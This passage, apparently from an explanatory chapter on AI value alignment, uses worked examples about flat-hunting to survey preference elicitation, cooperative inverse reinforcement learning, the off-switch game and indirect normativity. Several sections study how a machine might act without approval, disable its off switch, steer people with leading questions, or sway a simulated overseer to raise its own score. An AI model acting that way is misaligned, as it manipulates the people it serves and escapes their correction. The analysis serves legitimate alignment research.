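*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives a different reason for doubting any single objective. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain sets of principles that most people find compelling. One such principle is that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. Another is that making everyone happier and adding more people with worthwhile lives doesn't make a population worse. Together with two principles about equality, these produce a circle like the stamp collector's.

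Learning the objective from people doesn't help, because their answers to comparisons will reflect the same conflict. Eckersley therefore argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as how to allocate doctors' time, should not have an objective function in the strict sense. Their objectives should leave some outcomes unranked or attach a degree of confidence to each ranking, such as 70% confidence that one outcome is better than another.

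To break such a circle, the machine has to leave at least two of its comparisons open. Suppose, for example, that the principles imply that B is at least as good as A, that C is at least as good as B, and that A is better than C. If the machine keeps the first two rankings, transitivity makes C at least as good as A, so it can't treat A and C as unranked.

A partial ranking more accurately reflects what the machine knows, but it often gives no answer when someone needs one. A doctor can then decide, if one is available and there is enough time. If the machine has to act alone, it needs another rule for choosing among unranked outcomes, and the person may disagree with that rule too.

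Degrees of confidence have a different weakness. A machine that averages over Daniel's possible utility functions is still maximising a utility function, because the average is one too. If none of the functions mentions quiet, the average doesn't either, and the machine will maximise that average as hard as any other proxy. Uncertainty is a safeguard only if the machine also holds back when its hypotheses disagree, and at least one hypothesis includes whatever is missing. If the uncertainty never ends, the machine will also keep using resources on wants that Daniel might have but doesn't.

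### When caution ends in doing nothing

A very cautious machine would choose the option with the best worst case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if their machine may do anything that raises the proxy, it might gain very little revenue and destroy an enormous amount of diversity, however briefly it runs. The designers can rule this out only by switching it off immediately, so the best guaranteed gain is zero.

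The same reasoning would keep Daniel in his present flat. Suppose it scores 5 on all three criteria, so that A is 1.6 points better on the original weights. If A might be 5 points worse on a criterion nobody has mentioned, and that criterion might have more than 24% of the total weight, moving might be a mistake. If the unknown criterion could have more than half the weight, even a flat with full marks for rent, commute and size would fail this test, so the machine would keep advising him to stay whatever came on the market.

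To get any use out of the machine, people have to assume something about the gaps. In the website example, it was enough to assume that the machine is efficient and never destroys diversity without gaining anything. For Daniel, the agent might assume that anything he hasn't mentioned has at most a tenth of the weight. In the case above, flat A would then be at least 0.94 points better than his present flat, and he could move. But nothing in his file supports this assumption about how much he has left out.

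Limiting the search is another form of caution. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It chooses at random from the highest-scoring options, say the top 5%, instead of always taking the best one. Suppose the highest-scoring of 400 flats is cheap because its boiler leaks carbon monoxide. A maximiser would certainly choose that flat, while a quantilizer choosing from the top 20 would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing so.

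But Daniel usually gets a flat that scores a little lower than the best. The method also works only if dangerous flats are rare among the top twenty. If all twenty are cheap because they are above bars, choosing one at random won't help him sleep.

Doing nothing is not always safe either. In the model, switching the machine off leaves the world as it was. But if Daniel's current lease ends in June, a machine that keeps advising him to stay will leave him without a flat.

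## When should the machine ask instead of infer?

Daniel's agent can ask him what he wants instead of trusting an incomplete file or leaving him where he is. If the answer already follows from his file, working it out is usually less trouble than asking. If the file leaves the matter open, she has to estimate the value of the question, which is the expected gain from choosing after the answer instead of before it, minus the trouble of asking.

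### What an answer is worth

Suppose that, for the three flats scored on rent, commute and size, the three corner sets of weights are equally likely. Flat A then averages 6.72 points, B 5.89 and C 5.39, so the agent would recommend A without asking. If she knew Daniel's weights, she would recommend A when only rent matters (8 points) or when rent and commute matter equally (6.5), and C when all three criteria matter equally (6.67). Her recommendations would then average 7.06 points, so a full answer is worth about 0.33 points before she subtracts the cost of asking. If a point is worth £30 a month to Daniel, the answer is worth £120 over a year's lease, which is enough to justify a phone call but not a week of interviews.

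She can get this gain without knowing his exact weights. "Do you prefer A or C?" is worth just as much, because she learns from his answer which flat to recommend. "Does anything besides rent matter to you?" is worth nothing. If he says no, A is best, and if he says yes, A and C both average 6.08, so she can recommend A either way. "Does size matter to you?" is worth the full third of a point, although it removes the same amount of uncertainty on average as the question about rent, since each separates one of the three possibilities from the other two. For this reason, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, judge a question by how much it improves the recommendation, not by how much uncertainty it removes.

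The figure of 0.33 depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If every permitted set of weights is equally likely, and not just the three corners, C is better than A only one time in ten, and when it is better, the average difference is a third of a point. Asking Daniel to compare them is then worth 1/30 of a point, or £12 over the year.

These calculations assume that he answers correctly. Suppose instead that he gives the wrong answer to "A or C?" with probability *e*, and go back to the three equally likely corners. Compared with always recommending A, following his answer gains 1 point when he rightly says C, and loses 4 points or 1 point when he wrongly says C. The average gain is

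(1 − *e*)/3 − 4*e*/3 − *e*/3 = (1 − 6*e*)/3.

If the person answers wrongly one time in ten, the question is worth 0.13 points. If he errs more than one time in six, the agent should ignore his answer, so it may as well not ask.

The question's value also depends on which mistakes Daniel makes. Under the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1, he misjudges a 1-point difference 27% of the time and a 4-point difference only 2% of the time. His average error rate is 18.5%, which is more than one in six, but the question is still worth 0.13 points because he seldom misjudges the 4-point difference. In an example from Viappiani and Boutilier with five products and utilities between 0 and 1, the best question is worth 0.124 if the user never errs, 0.091 if she gives one wrong answer in ten, and 0.020 if her answers are extremely noisy.

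### How algorithms choose questions

An elicitation algorithm asks a question, updates its description of the person, and repeats this until it can make a good enough recommendation or the person wants to stop. A Bayesian algorithm keeps a probability for each possible utility function and looks for the question with the highest expected value. Except in simple cases, finding that exact question would keep the person waiting too long, so practical systems use shortcuts.

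A regret-based algorithm doesn't use probabilities. A common method, called the current-solution strategy, takes the option with the smallest maximum regret and asks the person to compare it with the option that could beat it by the most. For Daniel, these are A and C. B is never better than A, so whichever of A and C he prefers is the best flat for him, and this one question reduces the maximum regret to zero.

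Larger problems need more questions. Researchers tried the strategy on a simulated car-rental service in which a customer's wants depended on 150 unknown numbers. Each question asked whether one of these numbers exceeded a certain value, which a real customer could answer by choosing between an outcome and a gamble. Averaged over 45 trials, 80 questions reduced the maximum regret from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2%, and 160 questions reduced it almost to zero. The simpler rule of always asking about the number with the widest remaining range did much worse because it wasted questions on cars the firm didn't have. These results are encouraging, but the simulated customers made no mistakes, and few real customers would answer 80 questions to rent a car.

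An algorithm can also show someone several options and let her pick. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if people answer correctly, the best set of a given size to recommend is also a best question of that size. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to choose between showing the options she is most likely to want and showing those whose comparison is most informative.

The example of the flats shows why. Suppose the agent asks Daniel, "B or C?" If he says B, she can rule out equal weights and recommend A. If he says C, she recommends C. She might as well have shown him A and C, since he can choose between them at least as well as she can by using his answer. The theorem still holds if people make random errors at a constant rate, and it nearly holds if they make Boltzmann errors.

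The best set of recommendations may leave out the best single one. In a laptop example that Viappiani and Boutilier discuss, half the users care only about speed and half only about battery life. The best single recommendation is a middling laptop, with an average utility of 0.55. The best pair, the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life, gives every user a utility of 1. A pair of middling laptops gives only 0.6.

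### A game in which only the person knows the objective

In the methods so far, the person only answers questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats her as a second player, acting in the same world as the robot. Both receive her reward, but only she knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes her actions. Its objective is always to maximise her reward, so if she likes coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring her some, not to want coffee for itself.

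Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, she wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both players use their best strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

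Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared such behaviour with deliberate teaching in a simulation where a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were rewarding. In one case, a simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after learning from the teacher than from the expert.

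Working out the best strategies takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. A harder problem is that the best strategies come in pairs, one for the person and one for the robot. If the robot reads "one of each" as a lesson but the person was just tidying up the stock, it will learn the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow her strategy.

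### Why an uncertain machine gains by deferring

The same approach gives a machine a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a machine can sign a lease for Daniel. It assigns a 70% probability to the lease being worth 10 to him and a 30% probability to it being worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Signing immediately has an expected value of 4. If the machine waits for Daniel to decide and he judges perfectly, he approves the lease when it is good and refuses it when it is bad, so the expected value is 7. If he errs with probability *e*, the expected value is 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e*, or 7 − 10*e*. Waiting is therefore worth 3 − 10*e* more than signing. The table gives this difference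 for three levels of confidence.

| How often Daniel errs | Machine 70% sure the lease is good | 95% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | +2.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10% | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 30% | 0 | −2.5 | −3 |

Since the possible gain and loss are equal here, waiting is better exactly when Daniel is wrong less often than the machine would be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks that its action could be either good or bad for her. They also derive the gain when the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

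gain = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot).

Responsiveness is how much more likely a person is to allow an action if it is slightly better for her. If her decisions had nothing to do with her interests, responsiveness would be zero and overruling the robot would be a pure loss. The paper gives the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who shouldn't get the switch.

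Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a machine that doubts everything has no basis for choosing which plan to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

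The machine's starting probabilities matter for the same reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that both players know the probabilities of the action's possible values. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also assumes shared probabilities but describes them as unlikely in real applications. Suppose the evidence supports 70% confidence in Daniel's lease, but the machine is 95% sure, and Daniel errs one time in ten. The machine then expects to gain half a point by signing without him, when it would actually lose 2 points on average.

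### When the machine has nothing left to learn

A machine that is certain what Daniel wants gains nothing by waiting for his approval, and can expect to do worse by waiting if he might refuse by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine should wait only if the person never errs. Acting without approval is reasonable if the machine is right about what he wants, but dangerous if the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. The paper leaves that case to future work.

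Suppose, in the example of the bar under flat A, that the machine has no hypothesis in which noise matters. It is certain that A is 1 point better than C, so when Daniel refuses A because of the bar, it can only treat his refusal as a slip, which the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1 predicts 27% of the time. It can't learn from further refusals that noise matters to him, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

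The machine's designers could make it check how well its hypotheses explain Daniel's behaviour. Five refusals in a row would have a probability of about 0.14%, which should warn them that something is missing. They could also permanently reserve a probability of, say, 10% for a harm that nobody has listed. This reserve doesn't help the machine choose between flats, but it gives the machine a reason to ask. If the machine is never more than 90% sure of a lease, waiting for Daniel's approval is worthwhile as long as he errs less than 10% of the time. But the machine will never stop asking for approval. The designers also have to pick the 10% without evidence, and if Daniel errs more often than that, the reserve is too small.

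Even a machine that is certain about what a person wants may have reason to defer, since the person may know facts that the machine lacks. Daniel, for example, may have heard that builders are about to start work next door. But a machine may also stop deferring while it is still uncertain. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

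### When the machine can influence the answer

A machine that takes its values from people's answers may be able to predict those answers and change them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists some ways to change the answers, such as asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, or waiting until people are tired.

Suppose Daniel cares equally about rent, commute and size, and the machine measures its success by the weights he states at the end of the conversation. If he states equal weights, flat C scores 6.67. But if a leading question gets him to say that only rent matters, flat A scores 8. The machine's measured success rises by 1.33, while Daniel gets a flat that is 1 point worse for him.

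Armstrong analyses the problem with a deliberately absurd example. A machine can either bake one cake or kill three people. It assigns probability 1/2 to cakes being what is valuable and 1/2 to deaths, and it can ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, it kills the three people and counts each death at half value, for an expected utility of 1.5. Asking should be worth more, an average of 2, because the machine will either be told "cake" and bake one or be told "death" and kill three.

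A carelessly designed machine may fail to ask when it should. If it judges its future actions by its present, evenly split values, asking is worth only 1, so it doesn't ask. That mistake is easy to correct, but another problem remains. Suppose the machine can already predict that the answer will be "cake", but its values will change only if it hears the answer. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. If cakes were the easier option to produce, the machine would put great effort into hearing the answer.

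Armstrong's solution is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the machine expects, on average, to give each set of values later. A machine that expects to hear "cake" must then value cakes already, so it gains nothing by not asking. He shows that the condition must also hold given any further fact, because otherwise the machine could still benefit from avoiding news such as "the right thing is whichever is harder to make". But he doesn't know how to build a machine that meets the condition, and he thinks it may be too strict.

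His other proposal is to compensate the machine for changes in its values. Whenever its utility function changes, it receives an adjustment that cancels the expected gain or loss. In Daniel's case, the adjustment would be −1.33, so the machine would no longer gain by asking the leading question. But this only makes the machine indifferent to such changes, so it has no reason to ask useful questions or to protect the means by which people correct it. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

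Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids this form of the problem by treating the person's reward function as fixed and her answers only as evidence about it. A robot that pushed her into a false answer would get misleading evidence about what she wants. This design seems better when people have settled wants. But when the question itself produces the preference, there is no fixed reward function to learn from the answer, and the robot's designers have to decide which ways of asking are acceptable.

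### Questions that are too big to answer

People find it hard to put numbers on their own utilities, so Viappiani and Boutilier ask for comparisons and allow for errors. That works for laptops, which a user can picture. But if a machine plans a city's housing for the next century and asks Ruth to approve a plan she can't understand, her answer is no better than a coin toss. With the same stakes as in the lease example, a machine that is 70% sure of its plan would lose 2 points by waiting for her, so it should go ahead without her. The argument for deference therefore fails for the plans that are hardest for people to check.

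The machine could instead ask Ruth about parts of the plan, such as whether she would accept a smaller garden for a shorter journey to work. She can answer that from experience, and machines are good at combining many such answers. But this method works only if the value of the whole plan is a known combination of the values of its parts. If every street is pleasant but Ruth would hate living in the city as a whole, the machine won't learn that from her answers about gardens and journeys.

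## Can wants be defined by what a person would conclude after long reflection?

Ruth can't judge a plan for the city's next century by reading it after work. If she had a thousand years to study it, and every map, expert and computer she asked for, she might reach a view that deserves to count. An indirect definition, also known as indirect normativity, specifies a process of reflection like this one and defines her wants as whatever she would conclude at the end of it. The machine then has to work out that conclusion, which turns the problem of missing knowledge about Ruth into a very long inference.

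EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining an AI's values as those a rational agent would hold under idealised conditions. Such a definition could be as exact as Nesov demanded. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) surveys evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify, then calls theories of this kind promising.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

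The economist John Harsanyi distinguished two kinds of preference in 1977. A person's manifest preferences are those shown in her behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted his utilitarian ethics to promote true preferences.

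This definition handles some of Ruth's mistakes well. If she signs for Station Road because she wrongly believes Mill Lane has gone, her true preference is still for Mill Lane. If she picks Canal Street because the rent is lower, careful reasoning about the bills leads her to Station Road. But she already knows about the garden and her sister, and more facts may not help her decide how to weigh one against the other.

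The condition about her state of mind is also vague. Ruth might care more about her sister when she is lonely and more about money when she is calm, and somebody has to decide which state is better for choosing a flat.

Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences his ethics would promote. That is a defensible moral decision, but it doesn't show that a person would lose these desires after reflection. A spiteful neighbour may know every fact, reason carefully and still want Ruth to have a miserable winter.

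### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to an AI that would act for all of humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

On harder questions, the distance between decision and volition is greater. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should work out what people would want if four things were true of them:

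- They knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They thought faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI should leave the killing out of his volition.
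- They had grown up farther together. The AI should allow for how people would influence each other, and not imagine each of them reflecting alone in a padded cell.

The AI should act only where these extrapolations converge and where different people's wishes agree. People's wishes also determine how the extrapolation is done, so if someone wouldn't want one of their desires to count, it doesn't.

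Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less reliable. Spread is unpredictability, such as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when he wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

All three should weaken the AI's reasons to bring something about more than its reasons to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI shouldn't urge people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If spread and muddle become too great, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

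A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%, so agreement doesn't mean a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, and within two days of writing the essay he worried that such rules would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. He wanted the first version of the AI to work out what method of extrapolation people would prefer, and then switch to that method.

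The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right at the start. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that different acceptable starting points might lead to different final methods, each of which would endorse itself, in which case self-endorsement couldn't show which method was correct. He also specifies the extrapolation only as "something complicated", so his essay describes what a definition should achieve without supplying one.

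### Christiano's formalisation

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply one. With Ruth as the person, it works as follows:

1. Researchers collect very detailed data about Ruth.
2. The simplest program that reproduces the data stands in for her. Given any new input, this program determines what she would do.
3. The definition places this virtual Ruth in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as she likes. She can do research, run simulations and make copies of herself to work with.
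4. When she has finished, she outputs a number. The machine's goal is to make this number as high as possible.

The second step selects the simplest program because many programs fit any finite record. If the data were Ruth's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one program could store those answers and reply "no" to everything else. It would match the record perfectly but be useless for predicting her other answers. The stored list grows with every question, though, while a program that works as her brain does stays the same length, so with enough data the brain-like program is shorter.

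The number in the last step can depend on what the machine does, even though it is computed without any input. The virtual Ruth has enough computing power to simulate the real world, including the machine, and she can set the number according to how well things turn out there. The machine can then search for proofs as Nesov's program does, with her number as the utility.

Nobody has to carry out the reflection for the definition to be exact. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup>". No computer could count those primes, but their number has an exact value, and mathematicians can estimate it very well. About one in every 8.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> numbers below the limit is prime.

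A machine would have to estimate Ruth's conclusion without such a theorem. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that on reflection she would rate Canal Street 7 and Station Road 5, and a 40% chance that she would rate them 3 and 8. Canal Street then averages 5.4 and Station Road 6.2, so the machine should choose Station Road, although Ruth would probably prefer Canal Street. If it could learn her conclusion before choosing, the average rating of its choice would rise to 7.4, so it has a reason to find out more. These probabilities express logical uncertainty, which logical induction handles in theory but not yet in practice.

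The real Ruth's answers are only evidence about what the virtual Ruth would conclude, so the machine gains nothing by tricking her into a false answer. The same is true in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes this point about machines that learn values in general.

The machine might also use up everything within reach to improve its estimate of what Ruth would conclude after a thousand years' thought. That would be a mistake, since she would be very unlikely to conclude that she wanted the world used up for this purpose. But the machine has to be clever enough to work this out before it starts.

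Christiano claimed only that his proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but its precision gives critics something specific to criticise.

### Picking out the right person

The simplest program that fits the data might not be a model of Ruth alone. Christiano (2011) had already described this danger in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If the laws of nature are simple, the shortest program may describe the whole universe and then point to Ruth's place in it. Or a powerful agent might be running a simulation that reproduces the same data. If the shortest program pointed to that simulation, the agent could decide what "Ruth" does once the record ends. The definition doesn't exclude this possibility,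 though it sounds far-fetched.

The builders could write a simplified model of her instead, but they would have to decide what to leave out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hunger may make people less generous and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out. But knowing what hunger is like may also be part of why people sympathise with others who suffer. The conclusion after centuries of reflection could depend on this choice, so this seemingly technical decision would involve a value judgment.

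A later proposal called QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals) avoids building a separate model of the person. A user receives a question as a block of data, works on it for a fixed time and stores an answer. The definition then refers to the answer the user would have given to a different question. Leake and Persson worked out a mathematical version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

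The machine still has to predict what would have happened in that other case. The result also depends entirely on the user. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, which explains the approach of Leake and Persson's organisation, acknowledges that this approach gives one person the power to implement her values. For example, if she wanted as many diamonds as possible, the machine would produce diamonds.

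### Reading the standards in a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it. It works from this model instead of simulating a long life of reflection. The machine uses the model of a person's brain to select a decision algorithm, which describes how she turns her beliefs and values into choices. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure, summarise her behaviour compactly, and be charitable, meaning that it represents her as being as reasonable as the other requirements allow.

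The machine next has to work out what the states in this algorithm are about. According to *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, the machine starts with sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other concepts from them through logical and causal relations. It then looks for the standards the person uses to decide what to value, or even how to decide, and works out what those standards imply.

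Suppose Ruth wants to live near her sister but also thinks she shouldn't make important decisions out of guilt. If the machine finds that guilt is her only reason, her own standard counts against that want. The machine can conclude this without predicting a thousand years of her thoughts.

The drawback is that Ku's machine must separate Ruth's wants from her mistakes, and Mindermann and Armstrong proved that this can't be done from behaviour alone. Matching the brain's causal structure helps, as it did in the poker example, and the requirement of charity is a normative assumption that rules out more explanations. Christiano's proposal needs only a program that predicts what Ruth would do, so it doesn't have to choose between explanations that make the same predictions, like the five for Nadia's chess. The virtual Ruth has to sort her wants from her mistakes herself. She has time to add up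 the bills, but she may keep any bias that she never notices.

A commenter on the talk preferred Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of morality. The commenter also doubted that people's basic standards determine their moral views, which seem to depend heavily on the social competition around them. Some people may even want to prevent further reflection from changing their views, because their standing depends on never changing their minds. A machine could then correct those views only by overriding something they want.

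### Could the machine influence the conclusion?

When Christiano presented his proposal, readers asked whether the machine could influence the conclusion that defines its goal. The machine can't send the virtual Ruth a message, because she never exists. But she may simulate the machine to judge its actions, and its simulated behaviour could then affect her. An honest assessment might give the machine's best plan a score of 0.6, but the machine could score 1 if its simulated behaviour persuaded or frightened her into adopting a rule that is easy to satisfy. This resembles the leading question that a machine might ask Daniel, except that no real person would be present to notice it.

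The natural precaution is for her to finish reflecting before she looks at the machine. She would choose a scoring rule without input from it and then apply the rule to its actions. The machine could still raise its score by acting well, which is what the builders want, but it could not affect her choice of rule.

However, she might not be able to write a good rule without first studying what the machine would do under it. Defenders of the proposal replied that she could wait until she understood how to do this safely. That is reasonable advice, but her safety then depends on her own judgment, both here and with anything else she might run on a computer powerful enough to simulate agents cleverer than she is. Nobody knows how capable a person has to be to judge these risks well.

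### When the order of arguments matters

The definition also assumes that reflection would lead a person to a definite conclusion. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states this as the hypothesis that a given person's values would converge to some utility function if she had the right time and resources to reflect. Marcello Herreshoff has raised the worry that a person's conclusions may depend on the order in which she encounters the arguments and on her mood at the time.

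Suppose Ruth hears a good argument that people owe their families their company, then one that people should live wherever they will flourish. She accepts the first and so finds the second selfish. If she had heard them in the opposite order, she might have accepted the second and found the first oppressive. If no further thought would move her from either position, reflecting for longer wouldn't help. In the experiments on Savage's and Allais's arguments, some readers also switched from each side to the other, although they had only minutes to think rather than centuries.

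Much depends on whether reflection shrinks or magnifies small differences in a person's starting view. Suppose Ruth's view lies on a scale from −1 (family first) to 1 (flourishing first), and she starts at 0.01 in a good mood and −0.01 in a bad one. If each year of reflection halves the gap between these two views, it is only 0.00002 after ten years. But if each year doubles her distance from zero, she reaches one end of the scale within seven years, and her mood on the first day determines which end. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has reflected for long enough under controlled conditions.

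*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes a hopeful possibility, that the right values stand out so clearly that a person who had settled on slightly wrong ones would eventually notice and change. The post considers this possible but too uncertain to stake the future on. If the person doesn't change, the machine will optimize a slightly wrong objective as far as it can, which has the same dangers as optimizing any proxy.

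A more cautious builder could imagine Ruth reflecting many times, in different moods and with the arguments in different orders, and define her wants as only the conclusions she reaches every time. The test for a necessary preference is the same, except that it looks for agreement across utility functions instead of processes of reflection. The machine might learn that Ruth wants a warm flat and an honest landlord, but not whether the garden matters more to her than her sister. Yudkowsky likewise wants the AI to leave options open where extrapolations diverge.

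This protects Ruth from an arbitrary answer, but it gives her the least help with the questions she finds hardest. The builders must also choose which moods and orders to include, and if they include enough strange ones, hardly any conclusion will survive.

### Advisers who have become strangers

According to a related theory in philosophy, what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed version of her would advise. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could have all the relevant information, because some of it consists in knowing what it is like to live different lives. To compare a life spent in one village with a life of travel, the adviser would need to have experienced both. But part of village life may be knowing nothing else, and someone who remembers her travels can't experience that.

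One could imagine her forgetting each life before trying the next, then getting all her memories back at the end. But the lives might seem different in memory from how they felt at the time, and it isn't clear why her final judgment should be the correct one.

Sobel also pointed out that the adviser might find the actual person's life so poor compared with her own that she would think it not worth living. Peter Railton's 1986 version of the theory reduces this danger by asking what the adviser would want her actual self to want in her actual circumstances. An adviser with a refined palate needn't recommend expensive wine if the actual Ruth can't tell it from cheap wine. But the adviser might still be unsympathetic.

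Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who had absorbed so much information might have a different character, so the actual person could reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should have authority over her. Ruth has reason to listen to a version of herself who has added up the bills, because she can check the bills. She has much less reason to obey someone who shares her name and early memories but has changed beyond recognition over a thousand years. Yudkowsky's notion of distance describes this problem, and giving distant conclusions less influence limits the damage, but neither explains why those conclusions should have any authority.

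In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, Joe Carlsmith adds that one can idealise a person in many ways and that nothing about her may single out the correct one. Ruth could pick the process herself, but a better-informed Ruth might pick a different one, and choosing between them would require another process. He thinks our idealised selves may still have useful things to tell us, but that we can't always avoid deciding for ourselves what to value. On that view, a machine could inform Ruth's decision about the garden and her sister by predicting what she would conclude after several kinds of reflection, but she would still have to make the decision herself.

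### What the builders still have to know

With an indirect definition, the builders don't have to list Ruth's criteria, measure her weights or know about the bar in Canal Street, because the virtual Ruth remembers that she sleeps badly. She can also work out consequences that the real Ruth has never had time for. If some of Ruth's wants are unsettled, the process may settle them, but perhaps only because it happened to go one way rather than another.

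The definition still needs an accurate model of Ruth. Suppose that on each day of reflection there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model departs from what she would really have thought. A century has about 36,500 days, so the chance of getting through it without a departure is less than 3%. Such departures may not matter if reflection shrinks differences. Most faulty models of a brain would also produce nonsense, so the data would quickly rule them out. The dangerous ones match Ruth throughout the record and drift away from her later.

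The builders also have to choose the person, her surroundings and how long the process lasts. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this replaces the question of what is right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but they have no reliable intuitions about how long a simulation should run.

A shorter process would be easier to predict and would keep the conclusion closer to the person. Christiano later proposed a machine that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. His *Indirect decision theory* argues that actions may be easier to judge than whole possible worlds, and that the reflection need only be as wise as the machine. If Ruth would approve of an action because of a remote consequence, her approval can't guide a machine that can't predict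 it.

The imagined reflection must enable the person to judge options as well as the machine can. Suppose Nadia asks a machine to play chess for her, and it chooses the moves she would rate highest after long thought. Unless her hypothetical reflection included enough time or computing power to make her a much stronger player, the machine would pass over winning moves that it could find and she could not.

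## How well do current language models infer unstated wants?

Anyone can give Ruth's file to a language model and ask what she would think of a flat she hasn't seen. Language models are programs trained to continue text, and from that text they learn a great deal about what people of various ages, jobs and habits tend to want. This lets them guess at wants that can't be deduced from the file alone. Researchers have measured how good these guesses are, and the results depend heavily on what they compare the guesses with.

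### The average person and the individual

Suppose 70 of an agency's 100 clients prefer a quiet flat to a central one. A model that predicts "quiet" for everybody is right 70% of the time. A model that predicts "quiet" for 70 clients picked at random matches the overall split, but it is right for only 58% of clients on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model can therefore achieve high accuracy or match the group average without any information about what an individual client wants.

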